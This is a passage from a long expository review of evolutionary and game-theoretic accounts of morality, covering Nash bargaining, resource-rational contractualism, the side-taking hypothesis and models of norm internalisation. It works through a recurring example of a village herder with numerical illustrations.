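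Suppose the herder and the largest landowner can make cheese worth 100 units in a season if she runs a dairy on his land. Without an agreement, he would make 40 units in some other way and she would make 10. These amounts are their *outside options*. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that rational bargainers would choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over their outside options. This agreement is now known as the *Nash bargaining solution*. If the landowner receives *x*, he gains *x* − 40 and the herder gains (100 − *x*) − 10, or 90 − *x*. The product (*x* − 40)(90 − *x*) is highest halfway between 40 and 90, at *x* = 65.

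| Landowner's share | Herder's share | His gain | Her gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 10 | 40 | 400 |
| 65 | 35 | 25 | 25 | 625 |
| 80 | 20 | 40 | 10 | 400 |

Each party gains 25 units from the deal. The landowner's share is 50 plus half the difference between his outside option and hers, so he receives half a unit more for every extra unit he could make without her. If their outside options were equal, they would split the cheese evenly. In this account, power affects the terms through what each party could get without the other, and the landowner doesn't need to threaten anybody.

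In *Moral cognition as a Nash product maximizer* (2022), André, Debove and colleagues argue that evolution would lead people to this solution. They assume that selection favours people who appear to be good cooperative investments. Each interaction then affects a person's success both through what she gains now and through how her conduct affects who will want to deal with her later. These effects conflict because whatever she keeps, her partner does not get. In a two-player model, André and colleagues show that individuals who make this trade-off come to maximise the *generalised* Nash product at evolutionary equilibrium, the point at which no other way of making the trade-off would do better.

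A calculation much simpler than their model shows how reputation could lead to a product. Suppose the landowner offers every dairy partner the same terms, and the number of partners he attracts over his lifetime equals the number of units each of them gains. His lifetime gain is then his gain from each partner multiplied by each partner's own gain, which is the Nash product. If he keeps 80, each partner gains 10, so he attracts 10 partners and gains 40 from each, or 400 in all. If he keeps 50, he attracts 40 partners but gains only 10 from each, which is again 400. He does best by keeping 65, which brings him 25 partners and a gain of 25 from each, or 625.

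The generalised version raises each party's gain to some power before multiplying the gains together, so one gain can count for more than the other. If the number of partners the landowner attracted rose only with the square root of what he offered, he would do best to keep about 73. The prediction of 65 and 35 therefore depends on how strongly generosity attracts partners, as well as on the outside options. Other models also give mixed support for the Nash solution. Volkov notes that populations in Bruner's bargaining simulations favoured it in some set-ups but not in others.

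### Shortcuts for a costly negotiation

André and colleagues explain why people might judge in line with fair bargains, but not how they do it. Few people multiply gains in their heads to reach a judgement. *Resource-rational contractualism*, by Levine, Chater and colleagues, offers a psychological theory. It holds that the ideal way to settle a conflict of interests would be for everyone affected to negotiate over the case at hand. Because this takes time, information, mental effort and goodwill, people use shortcuts that usually come close to the same result. This is "resource-rational" in that it makes good use of limited resources.

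One shortcut is to imagine the negotiation instead of holding it. If you are hungry and an absent colleague keeps granola bars in her desk, you might imagine what she would say if you asked for one. The law lets doctors operate on an unconscious crash victim on the presumption that he would consent. It takes even less effort to recall what people agreed to in similar cases and do the same.

People can also save effort by making agreements that cover many cases. Some are rules about actions, such as no parking on a street after 8 p.m. A rule has to be general enough to be worth making and specific enough to give the right answer most of the time. Other agreements concern how much weight people should give to each other's interests. Friends, couples and colleagues seldom discuss this openly, but Levine and colleagues suggest that they negotiate it through their emotions. For example, when a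 boss celebrates one employee's birthday but forgets another's, the second employee resents it because he wants the boss to value him more, and he hardly cares about the cake itself.

This theory differs from the view that moral rules are rough guides to maximising total welfare. Levine and colleagues imagine ten tokens, each worth $1 to one person and $2 to another. Giving all ten to the second person produces the largest total, $20, but the first person gets nothing and has no reason to agree. The Nash bargaining solution gives each person five tokens, worth $5 to the first and $10 to the second. The total is $15, but Levine and colleagues expect most people to find this division fairer. They also cite experiments in which people who worked together to divide resources reached arrangements close to the Nash solution and considered them fair.

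If the theory is right, many group norms are past bargains kept as rules, while a personal judgement can be an estimate of what the parties would agree to now. The two will differ when a rule fits a case badly.

### When people think a rule may be broken

Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *When rules are over-ruled*, tested whether people consult an imagined bargain when they decide if someone may break a rule. They told 360 people recruited online about a man named Hank. A rich stranger offers Hank money to do something to his neighbour's property. Under the rule that only owners may alter their property, Hank should refuse. But if the stranger offers $1 million for painting the neighbour's mailbox blue, the neighbour would probably be delighted to agree in return for a share of the money.

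Sixty participants considered each of six inducements: $100, $1,000, $10,000, $100,000, $1 million, and a threat to kill Hank's son if he refused. Each participant judged ten requests, including painting the mailbox, cutting down a tree, spilling bleach on the lawn and demolishing the house. Another 100 people stated the smallest payment they would accept to let the stranger do these things to their own property.

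A participant who applied the property rule strictly would reject every request, while one who applied it more leniently would consider the damage but not the money offered. One who imagined the two neighbours negotiating would consider both, because Hank has to be able to pay what the neighbour would demand. On average, participants found Hank's compliance more acceptable when the offer was larger and less acceptable when people demanded more compensation for the damage. In a regression on the logarithms of the two amounts, the coefficients were 0.136 for the offer and −0.212 for the compensation demanded, both highly significant.

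Someone who only added up gains and losses would show the same pattern, so the experimenters also asked how much Hank should pay his neighbour. If the total gain only has to exceed the damage, Hank may keep all the money. But in a negotiation the neighbour could insist on compensation, or even on half the money, because the deal needs his consent. Levine and colleagues conclude from this and further studies that people sometimes judge by imagining a bargain, and that rules and outcomes alone cannot explain their judgements.

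About 60% of participants rejected every request they saw, and apart from the threat to the son, few combinations won the approval of more than half. Rules are supposed to save effort in familiar cases, yet most participants stuck to the rule even though the experimenters had deliberately chosen strange cases for which people would have no ready answer. Participants may have reasoned that Hank could not know what his neighbour would want. The sums people demanded for the same damage varied widely, and a mailbox that a grandfather carved is worth more to its owner than a new one. But if the theory attributes a refusal to a stored rule and an acceptance to an imagined bargain, it also needs to predict which one a given person will use.

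Experiments with real incentives suggest that imagined agreements also affect how people act. In *Contractualist Moral Decision Making*, Le Pargneux, Chater and Zeitoun (2021) used a game in which the players could get the last five tickets only if the first player destroyed a ticket belonging to the second. They found that players' decisions and moral judgements were consistent with contractualism, and hard to explain by rules against harm or by adding up the outcomes.

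In these experiments neither party had an obvious advantage. If moral judgements follow bargains, they should also favour whichever party could better do without the deal. Le Pargneux and Cushman tested this in five preregistered experiments with 3,025 Americans, reported in *Moral Judgment Is Sensitive to Bargaining Power*. In one story, Frank has dropped his wedding ring down a well and Sam has dropped a cheap watch. One of them has to climb down into the mud while the other holds the rope. Participants rated how appropriate it would be for one man to ask the other to go, on a scale from 0 to 100. Across seven such stories, the average was 60.2 when the party with less to lose asked and 42.3 when the party with more to lose did. When the party flatly refused to do the unpleasant job, rather than asking the other to do it, the averages were 53.3 and 32.1.

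These participants had no stake in the outcome, so they were not just favouring themselves. But they paid little attention to the size of the advantage. In the third experiment, Le Pargneux and Cushman varied how much the weaker party stood to lose, for example a bonus of $1,000, $10,000 or $100,000. The average rating of his refusal barely changed, from 32.5 at the lowest stakes to 31.0 at the highest, although the Nash solution would give him worse terms as his position weakened. People seem to consider who needs the deal more, but not how much more. This fits the rough shortcuts that resource-rational contractualism describes, but is much weaker evidence that people estimate a Nash product.

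### How the same faculty produces different verdicts

Two people can judge by the same method and disagree because they believe different things about the facts. Suppose the herder believes the landowner would make only 20 units without her dairy, while he believes he would make 50. She will think a fair split gives him 55 units and her 45, and he will think it gives him 70 and her 30. They are 15 units apart, though both sincerely want a fair bargain. They can also misjudge the gains, since neither knows exactly how much the other values cheese, leisure or independence.

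These errors can be systematic. Le Pargneux and Cushman cite experiments in which players with an advantage formed self-serving views of fairness, while disadvantaged players sometimes erred against themselves. So even if the herder and the landowner have inherited the same sense of fairness, each may sincerely reach an answer that favours themselves. This makes it hard to distinguish an estimate of a fair bargain from self-interest. One test would be to show the herder the landowner's accounts. Proof that he could make 40 without her should change her view of what he deserves if she is estimating a bargain, but only her view of what she can get if she just wants more.

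People also disagree about who is a party to the bargain. Suppose the dairy would foul a stream and leave a household downstream 30 units worse off. Someone who counts only the two partners will approve of the dairy, since both gain from it. Someone who also counts the household will reason that it would consent only if it received at least 30 units, which would leave the partners at most 20 units of gain to share instead of 50. These two people can agree on every fact about the dairy and still disagree about whether it is wrong.

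Even when everyone agrees about a particular case, they may think the group's rule gets it wrong. The village might have a custom that dairy partners split the proceeds equally. Most partners have similar outside options, so an equal split is close to what they would negotiate, and neighbours can easily see whether anyone has broken the rule. But for the landowner and the herder, an equal split is 15 units away from the Nash solution. The landowner can think, without contradiction, that the custom is good for the village but unfair to him.

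A rule can also outlast the conditions that once made it fair. Suppose the village had instead settled on 65 to 35 when people without land had no other work, and a new road now lets the herder earn 40 units in town. Her outside option now equals the landowner's, so the Nash solution is an even split. Until someone reopens the question, the village will enforce terms that nobody would negotiate today. Levine and colleagues think that people revise moral standards through this kind of renegotiation, when the world changes or when someone finds an arrangement that is better for everybody.

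The dissenters in these cases appeal to a standard that the other side may share, so they have some chance of persuading it. If rules simply served the strong, the dissenters would only be people who lose from the rule. Their chance of persuading the other side depends on how much of the disagreement is about facts. For example, the herder can prove what she earns in town, but she may be unable to prove that the household downstream ought to count.

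### Bargains that people condemn

In a 2026 commentary on resource-rational contractualism, Malter and Metcalfe object that a rational bargain need not be a moral one. They gave participants two scenarios and asked whether an outcome that was optimal in Nash's sense was moral. More than 80% of participants called the outcome immoral in one scenario, and "immoral" was also the most common answer in the other.

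These results count against identifying morality with the Nash bargaining solution. They count less against the weaker claim that people often judge by imagined agreements, because two scenarios cannot show how often judgements and bargains differ. Malter and Metcalfe also refer to Nash equilibria, a different concept. A Nash equilibrium is any outcome that no player can improve on by changing only his own choice. In the demand game, a 7–3 split of the 10 units is an equilibrium, but players with equal outside options would negotiate an even split. A person who condemns such an equilibrium may be judging it by the bargaining standard.

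Levine and colleagues themselves describe bargains that many people condemn. A worker with no better option may accept a very low wage in terrible conditions. Both sides are better off with the deal, and the Nash solution predicts that the employer will get the larger share. If the landowner could make 60 without the herder and she could make nothing without him, he would get 80 and she would get 20. If he could make all 100 alone, there would be no joint gain to divide, and she would get nothing however hungry she was, though most people believe that she would still have some rights.

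Levine and colleagues reply that their theory does not cover every moral judgement. They point out that many people are also drawn to the opposite view, that any deal is acceptable if both sides freely consent to it. They also suggest that belief in universal rights may come from standards that people first developed for ordinary bargains and then applied to everyone. Checking what each stranger could offer or withhold would take effort, so a general rule of respect might be a useful shortcut. But we would expect people to set a shortcut aside when it is obviously wrong, as some of Hank's judges did with the property rule. People often continue to respect others even when everyone knows those others have nothing to offer.

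Lloyd argues in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism* that the theory leaves out more than its supporters admit. Animals and people not yet born cannot negotiate, yet many people think it wrong to harm them. A theory of bargaining gives no reason to include a cow in the bargain, even if someone could imagine what she would accept if she could talk. Lloyd adds that Levine and colleagues underestimate how many judgements their rivals can explain with rules or consequences alone.

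Contractualists also disagree about how much their theory explains. People condemn some acts that seem to harm nobody, such as consensual incest or eating certain foods. Levine and colleagues say their account does not explain these judgements, while André and colleagues think an evolutionary version can. A theory that covered them would be more ambitious but harder to refute, because one can usually think of some indirect harm that an imagined bargainer might object to.

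A more basic doubt is whether game theory can explain morality at all, and Volkov reviews the main criticisms. The philosopher Justin D'Arms objects that modellers seldom define the morality or justice they are trying to explain. Their models show a population coming to divide things equally, but morality also involves feeling guilty for taking too much and thinking that others who do so deserve blame. Players could learn to avoid greedy demands simply because they earn less, without feeling guilty. Philip Kitcher makes a similar point about the moral concepts that accompany the behaviour. J. McKenzie Alexander, who built many such models himself, came to doubt that any of them could capture people's moral motives.

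Partner choice partly answers D'Arms. Someone who shares only when it benefits her will cheat whenever she thinks she can get away with it, and she will sometimes be wrong. If getting caught once drives away her partners for years, she might do better with a sincere dislike of cheating. Guilt would then be useful because it keeps her honest even when she calculates that cheating would benefit her.

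Volkov replies by specifying what the models should explain. He adopts emotionism, a family of views that tie moral judgement to emotions such as guilt and anger, and defines those emotions by what they do. A modeller can then represent them in simulated agents, and Volkov offers a computational model as a proof of concept. This answers Alexander's claim that no such model is possible, at least for people who accept emotionism. He leaves for later work the separate complaint that the models' assumptions do not match the conditions in which early humans lived.

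## Moral judgement as a way of choosing sides

When the herder scolds her neighbour for his two extra cows, other households watch. Some have plenty of grass and no dealings with him, yet they may condemn him too. A theory of bargaining explains why people drop a partner who breaks fair terms, but it is less clear why people with nothing at stake care who was right.

The psychologists DeScioli and Kurzban (2013), in *A solution to the mysteries of morality*, proposed that moral judgement evolved because it helped onlookers decide whom to support in a fight. They argue that most animals only have to assess a single opponent, but a human who looks weak can become dangerous when others help him, whether by throwing stones or by spreading gossip. Onlookers often have ties to both sides, so they will damage at least one relationship whatever they do. They also have to guess whom the other onlookers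 will support, because a fight between evenly matched sides is long and damaging for everyone in it.

### Three ways to choose a side

*The side-taking hypothesis for moral judgment* (DeScioli, 2016) compares three ways onlookers can choose sides. They can support whoever has the higher status, support their own friends, or oppose whoever they judge to have acted more wrongly.

Suppose twelve households have six disputes in a year, each over something worth 20 units. Every household is a party to one dispute and a bystander to the other five, so each dispute has ten bystanders. A bystander loses 1 unit for every bystander on the opposing side.

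If the bystanders side with the higher-ranking household, they all take the same side and nobody fights. The highest-ranking household always wins its dispute and the lowest-ranking always loses. If the bystanders support their friends, they split five against five, and each bystander loses 5 units per dispute, or 25 over the year. Each party to a dispute has an even chance of winning, worth 10 units on average. If the bystanders all judge by the same known rule, nobody fights, and a household that is in the right half the time also gets 10 units on average.

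| Bystanders support | Highest household: own dispute | Lowest household: own dispute | Loss from watching five disputes | Highest household: total | Lowest household: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The higher status | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Their friends | 10 | 10 | 25 | −15 | −15 |
| Whoever kept the rule | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

When people support status, the highest household knows that it will win any quarrel, so everyone below it has some reason to fear being bullied. The lowest household seems to do better than when people support friends, but if the highest household starts one more quarrel and takes 20 units from it, the lowest household ends the year with −20. Alliances protect people against such a bully, but they work like an arms race, in which each household needs friends because the others have them. DeScioli cites ethnographies of societies without strong policing,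 where a trivial squabble can grow into a brawl among hundreds of people.

Judging by a rule avoids both problems, because the bystanders agree on a side without always siding with the same people. The rule works like a traffic light. Drivers benefit because everyone reads the signal the same way, and red could just as well mean go if everyone read it that way. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, an arrangement in which each person does best to follow a signal as long as the others follow it too.

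### Dissent before and after a rule is settled

On this theory, the herder has another reason to scold her neighbour even though she dislikes the quota. Suppose the largest landowner accuses him, and the other nine bystanders all condemn him. She loses nothing if she joins them, but if she defends him, she faces nine opponents and loses 9. She therefore does better by condemning him, whatever she thinks of the rule.

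If the nine are instead split five to four, she loses 4 units by joining the larger side and 5 by joining the smaller, so she loses only 1 unit more by dissenting. Suppose defending the neighbour is worth 4 units to her, because a precedent for equal shares would later bring her more grass. With zero, one or two allies, she would lose 9, 7 or 5 units more by defending him than by condemning him, so she condemns him. With three allies, the difference falls to 3 units and she defends him, though her opinion of the quota hasn't changed.

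People therefore have most reason to argue about a rule before the group has settled on it. DeScioli calls moral debates "meta-fights", fights over how fights will be settled. Suppose a poor household takes milk from a rich one that refused to share. The poor household is in the wrong under a rule against stealing, but the rich one is in the wrong under a rule against refusing to share. Bystanders could use either rule to agree on which side to take, but each household has reason to prefer the rule that favours it. Both also have reason to be moderate, because they gain nothing from a rule that nobody else will use.

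In *The evolved functions of morality*, Kurzban applies the same reasoning to punishment. He begins with a woman in Iran who received 74 lashes for failing to cover her hair in public. In his view, people demand punishment to show which side they are on, and demanding a stern rebuke would show this as clearly as demanding torture. This would explain how penalties can become so cruel, but not why most people want heavier penalties for murder than for petty theft.

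### Whether people favour the rule that pays them

In *Equity or equality?*, DeScioli, Massenkoff and colleagues (2014) tested whether people's moral principles follow their interests. They recruited participants online and randomly assigned one member of each pair to be the Typist and the other the Checker. The Typist transcribed three paragraphs, and the Checker transcribed one of the same three. If their versions matched, the pair earned a cash reward, which the Typist divided either equally or in proportion to the work (75% for the Typist and 25% for the Checker). Both participants rated how fair and how moral each division was.

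The Statesman, the student newspaper of Stony Brook University, reported how the Typists divided the money in each of the three experiments.

| Experiment | What differed | Typists who took 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Typist did three times the work | 81% |
| 2 | Same work, with ratings before and after participants learned their roles | 72% |
| 3 | Both transcribed one paragraph | 22% |

In the first experiment, which had 90 participants, Typists rated the proportional division as fairer and more moral, while Checkers favoured the equal one. The second experiment showed that learning their roles could cause participants to disagree in this way. Newswise's summary of the study, *People change their moral values to benefit themselves over others* (2014), describes how participants' ratings moved within minutes towards the rule that paid them more. In the third experiment, Typists had no extra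 work to justify a larger share, and their ratings no longer moved in their own favour.

DeScioli and Kurzban's theory predicts both the bias and its limit, because it holds that people advocate whichever rule suits them among those that others might accept. However, a Typist with three paragraphs to transcribe might sincerely think that work deserves reward, and notice this more when the work is hers. That would also explain the result of the third experiment, which removed the extra work and with it the reason for unequal pay. The hypothesis of self-interested enforcement also predicts the bias, so the experiment cannot show that moral judgement evolved for choosing sides.

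Other experiments confirm that people choose principles selectively. In *Egocentric Fairness Perception*, 34 people proposed how to divide a sum to which they and a partner had contributed unequally. They kept an average of 64% when they had contributed more and 46%, which was not significantly different from half, when they had contributed less. So people tended to divide the sum equally when they had contributed less, but claimed a larger share when they had contributed more, though less than their full contribution.

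This bias can persist when people no longer gain from it. In a large online experiment, Pace and van der Weele (2021) randomly gave some participants an advantage. These participants kept more of the money and paid less attention to information about who had earned it by merit. They still showed a weaker form of the bias when they later divided money between other people. Apparently, they had started to see the situation differently and were not just making a case to an audience.

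The bias is also hard to remove. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* reports five preregistered studies of how people judge the character of someone whose conduct benefits them. Making participants feel accountable for their judgements did not consistently reduce the bias. Teaching them about it helped in one study, but a later study did not replicate the result.

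If people moderate their demands to win support, they should judge more selfishly when they have more allies. Kubinski's *Coalitional Bargaining over Fairness* (2016) tested this with a game in which players in two roles with opposed interests voted on how to divide a reward, and found only qualified support. Kubinski also cites a finding that, among rich men, the physically strong oppose economic redistribution more than the weak do, while among poor men the strong support it more. This fits the idea that people press their interests harder when they expect to win, but the correlation could have many causes.

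Interests may also influence opinions that seem unrelated to them. Kurzban, Amber Dukes and Jason Weeden argued this about attitudes to recreational drugs in *Sex, Drugs and Moral Goals* (2010). People who commit to one partner and invest heavily in their children have more to lose if those around them are promiscuous. They associate drugs with parties and casual sex, so a rule against drugs would serve their interests. In surveys of nearly a thousand people, those less open to casual sex disapproved more of drug use. Once the analysis included attitudes to sex, political and religious views predicted opinions about drugs much less well.

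Quintelier and colleagues (2013) found the same link among students in Belgium, the Netherlands and Japan. Karinen and colleagues (2021) found it in a large sample of Finnish twins and siblings, and concluded that many of the same genes influence both attitudes. The correlation therefore looks robust, but its explanation is less certain. A cautious or easily disgusted person might dislike both drugs and casual sex without having any stake in how others live. Following people as their circumstances change could help distinguish the explanations. If strategy matters, their views on drugs should become stricter after they marry and more lenient after they divorce, even if their temperament stays the same.

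### Why rules have the content they do

DeScioli and Kurzban's main evidence that morality is for choosing sides is that people judge acts as well as their outcomes. Most people think it permissible to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but wrong to push someone off a footbridge to stop it. If moral judgement had evolved to produce the best results, people should approve of both, since each kills one person to save five. People also condemn acts that harm nobody or even benefit those involved, such as birth control and lending at interest.

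One reply is that people refuse to push the man off the footbridge because they follow a rule of thumb that usually helps others. Against this, DeScioli cites an experiment in which participants were more willing to kill one brother to save five brothers than to kill one stranger to save five strangers. If the refusal came from a crude form of altruism, it should not weaken when the people involved are close kin. But other theories can also explain why people judge acts. Someone who imagines a bargain can object to the push because the man would never agree to it. The evidence is therefore stronger against theories based on total welfare than against contractualist ones.

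The side-taking theory also puts few limits on the content of rules. Kurzban writes that it doesn't matter which acts people moralise, as long as they agree. This fits the variety of rules across cultures and allows for rules that make everybody worse off, but it fits less well with what rules have in common. If any agreed signal would do, we should find societies that condemn people for refusing to steal. Kurzban accepts that cultural selection removes many harmful rules, citing the decline of bans on lending at interest. In his popular essay *Morality: The Amazing Side-Taking Machine*, DeScioli adds that groups need rules for their most common fights, such as those over violence, sex and resources. This explains which subjects rules cover, but not which side they favour.

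It is also unclear why people would use acts as the signal for choosing sides. Thieves usually avoid witnesses, so bystanders often have to choose sides over something none of them saw. A coin tossed in the village square would be easier for everyone to observe. DeScioli and Kurzban mention that people have sometimes settled disputes by casting lots or by ordeal, but these methods are much rarer than accusations of wrongdoing.

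A defender could answer that choosing sides by coin toss would encourage people to start quarrels. In the village of twelve households, a household that seized something worth 20 units would have an even chance of keeping it, an average gain of 10. Under a rule against seizing things, it would gain nothing and face eleven hostile neighbours. This is a good reason to judge acts, but it implies that moral rules are useful because they deter harmful conduct. DeScioli rejects deterrence as the function of moral judgement, partly because research suggests that people punish to give wrongdoers what they deserve.

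### Whether bystanders use moral judgement to choose sides

DeScioli and Kimbrough (2018) observed side-taking directly in *Alliance Formation in a Side-Taking Experiment*. In groups of eight, two players at a time fought over an indivisible resource worth real money, and whoever had more supporters won it. Each player ranked the others by loyalty and automatically supported whichever disputant they had ranked higher. The experimenters varied how much players knew about one another's loyalties and whether they could send public messages.

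Players quickly formed alliances, especially when they could see others' loyalties. They showed little sign of supporting whoever was strongest when they couldn't send messages. When they could communicate, some groups invented a rotating ranking of players, so that everyone took the same side and the winnings evened out over time.

These results support the claim that people readily form rival alliances, but they do not show that people use moral judgement to escape them, because the disputants had done nothing for bystanders to judge and players could only rank people. The rotas show that a group can coordinate fairly without condemning anyone. A more direct test would let one player take something from another, vary whether the group had agreed on a rule against taking, and see whether the taker's friends sided against him.

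The theory also assumes that bystanders have to take a side. In most species, animals stay out of fights between others, and people often do the same. Suppose that a household loses 2 units of goodwill by refusing to help either party. Nobody would then join an evenly matched fight, because joining means losing 5. The yearly loss from disputes among friends would fall from 25 units to 10, and each household would end with 0 instead of −15. A household would still do better under a rule, ending with 10, but the advantage would be much smaller. The case for moral side-taking is strongest where staying neutral loses a lot of goodwill, as in a feud between families that have both married into yours.

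In DeScioli's account, moral judgement is only one way of choosing sides. A bystander's best way of choosing depends on how the others choose, so a group may settle some disputes by rank, some by loyalty and some by moral rules. This is realistic, but it makes the theory harder to refute. If a man's brother steals, the theory can explain standing by him as loyalty or reporting him to the police as moral judgement. It needs to predict which disputes people will settle in which way.

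### The lone dissenter

Side-taking explains fairly well why someone might turn against a friend or relative. Kurzban's example is the Unabomber, an American who sent bombs through the post and whose brother turned him in. The brother sided with everybody else against his own kin. A person who condemns what everyone else accepts is harder to explain, since she loses allies without gaining the support of a larger group.

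In their earlier paper *Mysteries of Morality* (2009), DeScioli and Kurzban suggested that conscience is partly a defence against punishment by third parties, warning people away from acts that others would condemn. If this were all conscience did, it should follow local rules closely, and nobody in the herder's village would feel guilty about grazing by the quota. The theory also has trouble with people who keep a conviction for decades without telling anyone, because a private opinion cannot recruit allies. A supporter could say that a dissenter is making an early bid for a new rule, or has misjudged how much support she will get. Both must happen often, but neither explains a conviction that is kept secret.

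The philosopher P. Kyle Stanford offered a different account in *The Difference Between Ice Cream and Nazis* (2018). People experience liking ice cream as a fact about themselves, but they experience the wrongness of genocide as binding on everyone, even if nobody minded genocide. Stanford calls this second kind of experience *externalisation*. He asks why evolution did not simply give humans a strong desire to cooperate, as it gave them a desire for food.

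He answers that people with such a desire would be easy to exploit. Suppose sharing takes 4 units from the giver and brings the receiver 6, and half the population shares while the other half only takes. When two sharers meet, each gains 2. When a sharer meets a taker, the sharer loses 4 and the taker gains 6. If people meet at random, sharers lose 1 on average and takers gain 3. But if sharers deal only with other sharers, they gain 2 and takers gain nothing. Someone who feels that sharing is binding on everyone will share and will also demand it of her partners, so others are less likely to exploit her generosity. This is a form of partner choice, but it also explains why people link following a rule themselves to demanding that others follow it.

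Stanford's account helps explain how a lone dissenter experiences her view. If the herder thinks that equal shares are right, she thinks her neighbours are wrong, rather than just different in taste, and would prefer to deal with people who agree with her. The account does not explain why she came to believe in equal shares when her neighbours believe in the quota. It also implies that a dissenter who rejects every partner with different standards may have nobody left to work with.

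Both theories can explain why morality feels objective, so that feeling is not evidence for one over the other. Kubinski summarises DeScioli and Kurzban's view that it helps bystanders coordinate, since people who think that a wrong is simply a wrong have less room to make exceptions for their friends. The theories differ more in what they predict when someone learns that nobody shares her moral conviction. If moral judgement is mainly for choosing sides, her conviction should weaken as she loses hope of support, and recover if allies turn up. If moral judgement protects cooperators, she should keep judging by the same standard and become more selective about whom she deals with.

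An experimenter could tell participants how many others share their view, then ask them privately to rate an act and choose a partner. The results would need careful interpretation because people also treat a majority's opinion as evidence. A herder who learns that all her neighbours approve of the quota might reasonably wonder whether they know something about the pasture that she doesn't.

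## Why people adopt their group's norms only in part

The herder's three children are all taught to respect the grazing quota. One comes to feel guilty at the thought of grazing an extra cow. Another keeps to the quota only when someone is watching, and the third decides, like her mother, that equal shares would be right. A theory of internalisation has to explain why children adopt any norm as their own, since a child who obeyed only when it benefited her would seem to do better. It also has to explain why children rarely adopt everything they are taught.

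### Why selection might favour internalisation

In *The hitchhiker's guide to altruism* (2003), the economist Herbert Gintis proposed an explanation for why people internalise norms, including some that harm them. Much of what children learn from their elders benefits them, such as which plants to avoid and how to store grain. A child who internalises these lessons will follow them even when she is tired or tempted, without having to test each one herself, so genes for internalising norms can spread. Elders can then also teach children norms that benefit others but harm the child, and these norms "hitchhike" on the useful ones.

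Suppose a child learns ten norms. Eight would each add 3 units to her lifetime fitness, and two would each reduce it by 4. If she internalises all ten, she gains 24 − 8 = 16, while a child who internalises none gains nothing. But a child who could identify and reject the two harmful norms would gain 24. Gintis's argument is therefore strongest if children cannot easily tell which norms will benefit them, and selection should favour children who become better at telling.

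The biologist Robert Trivers explained in *Parent-Offspring Conflict* (1974) why children should resist some of what even devoted parents teach them. A mother is equally related to all her children, but each child is more closely related to itself than to its siblings. Suppose a boy could give up food worth 3 units to him so that his full brother gains 5. Their mother does better if he shares, because 5 is more than 3. But by Hamilton's condition, his brother's gain counts for only half as much to the boy as his own would, or 2.5, so selection favours keeping the food. The mother and the boy disagree whenever the brother's gain is between one and two times the boy's loss. For half-brothers, the upper limit is four times.

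Trivers predicted that parents would teach their children to be more generous than the children would choose to be, and that the children would resist. An unrelated elder would have even less reason to care what the child loses. If this is right, children should accept advice about poisonous plants more readily than advice about giving way to a brother, and an only child should have fewer lessons about giving way to resist. The theory explains less about norms such as the grazing quota, where parents and children mostly gain or lose together.

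In *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization* (2017), Sergey Gavrilets and Peter Richerson simulated how the capacity to internalise norms could evolve. Individuals could take part in collective actions and punish those who did not. They chose the actions whose outcomes they valued most. At first they valued only material payoffs, but they could evolve to value following a norm for its own sake, to varying degrees.

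Someone who has only partly internalised a norm may obey it only when they lose little by doing so. Suppose a woman would lose 3 units by helping to defend her village, and would value helping at 5 units if she had fully internalised the norm. If she has internalised it halfway, she values helping at 2.5, which is less than she would lose, so she stays at home. She would help if the loss fell to 2.

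In the simulations, internalisation evolved under a wide range of conditions, and much more easily when groups promoted punishing free riders than when they promoted only participation. Intermediate levels of internalisation were usually the most common. In some cases, a few "oversocialised" individuals made extreme sacrifices for the group whatever they lost, and a few "undersocialised" ones ignored norms altogether. The simulations show how selection could leave people with different capacities for internalisation, but they do not explain what a particular person will come to think right.

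### How conduct can change a personal norm

In a later model, Gavrilets (2021), in *Coevolution of actions, personal norms and beliefs about others in social dilemmas*, assumed that people have this capacity and asked what happens to their norms over a lifetime. A person chooses an action *x*, such as how many days a month to graze the pasture. Her personal norm is *y*, her normative expectation is *ỹ* and her empirical expectation is *x̃*. An outside authority, such as a government or a priest, may also promote an action *G*. She tries to maximise

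*u* = π(*x*, *x̃*) − ½*A*₁(*x* − *y*)² − ½*A*₂(*x* − *ỹ*)² − ½*A*₃(*x* − *x̃*)² − ½*A*₄(*x* − *G*)².

The first term, π, is her material payoff, which depends on what she does and what she expects others to do. The second is her discomfort at acting against her own norm (cognitive dissonance). The third is the disapproval or punishment she expects from her peers for departing from what they think is right. The fourth is her discomfort at behaving differently from them, and the fifth is the penalty or discomfort of defying the authority. The numbers *A*₁ to *A*₄ vary from person to person.

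Because the penalties grow with the square of the distance, the best action is a weighted sum of the values that each term favours:

*x* = *B*₀θ + *B*₁*y* + *B*₂*ỹ* + *B*₃*x̃* + *B*₄*G*,

where θ is the action that would bring her the most material benefit and the weights *B* add up to 1. Suppose there is no authority and the herder would profit most from grazing 20 days a month. She thinks 8 days is right, believes that others think 12 is right, and expects them to graze 14. If her weights are 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3, she grazes

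0.1 × 20 + 0.4 × 8 + 0.2 × 12 + 0.3 × 14 = 11.8 days.

She exceeds her own norm by almost four days, even though it has the largest weight. After acting, she sees the average action *X* of the others and revises her norm and her two expectations. In the notation of later experiments, their new values are

*y*′ = *y* + α₁(*x* − *y*) + β₁(*X* − *y*) + γ₁(*G* − *y*)

*ỹ*′ = *ỹ* + α₂(*y* − *ỹ*) + β₂(*X* − *ỹ*) + γ₂(*G* − *ỹ*)

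*x̃*′ = *x̃* + α₃(*ỹ* − *x̃*) + β₃(*X* − *x̃*) + γ₃(*G* − *x̃*).

Each β moves a value towards what others do, and each γ moves it towards what the authority promotes. The three αs represent different mental processes. The first brings her norm closer to her own conduct, so that she comes to approve of what she has done. The second represents social projection, the tendency to assume that others think as she does. The third represents the assumption that people will do what they think is right. The review *Modelling social norms* describes such equations as extensions of the DeGroot model, a classic account of how people's opinions shift in response to other people's.

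Suppose the others graze 16 days on average. If α₁ and β₁ are both 0.1, the herder's norm rises to 8 + 0.1 × 3.8 + 0.1 × 8 = 9.18 days. With α₂ = 0.2 and β₂ = 0.3, her normative expectation rises to 12.4, and with α₃ = 0.1 and β₃ = 0.5, her empirical expectation rises to 14.8. Next month she grazes about 12.6 days. She now grazes more than before and objects to it less, although nobody has argued with her or punished her.

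### When norms converge and when differences persist

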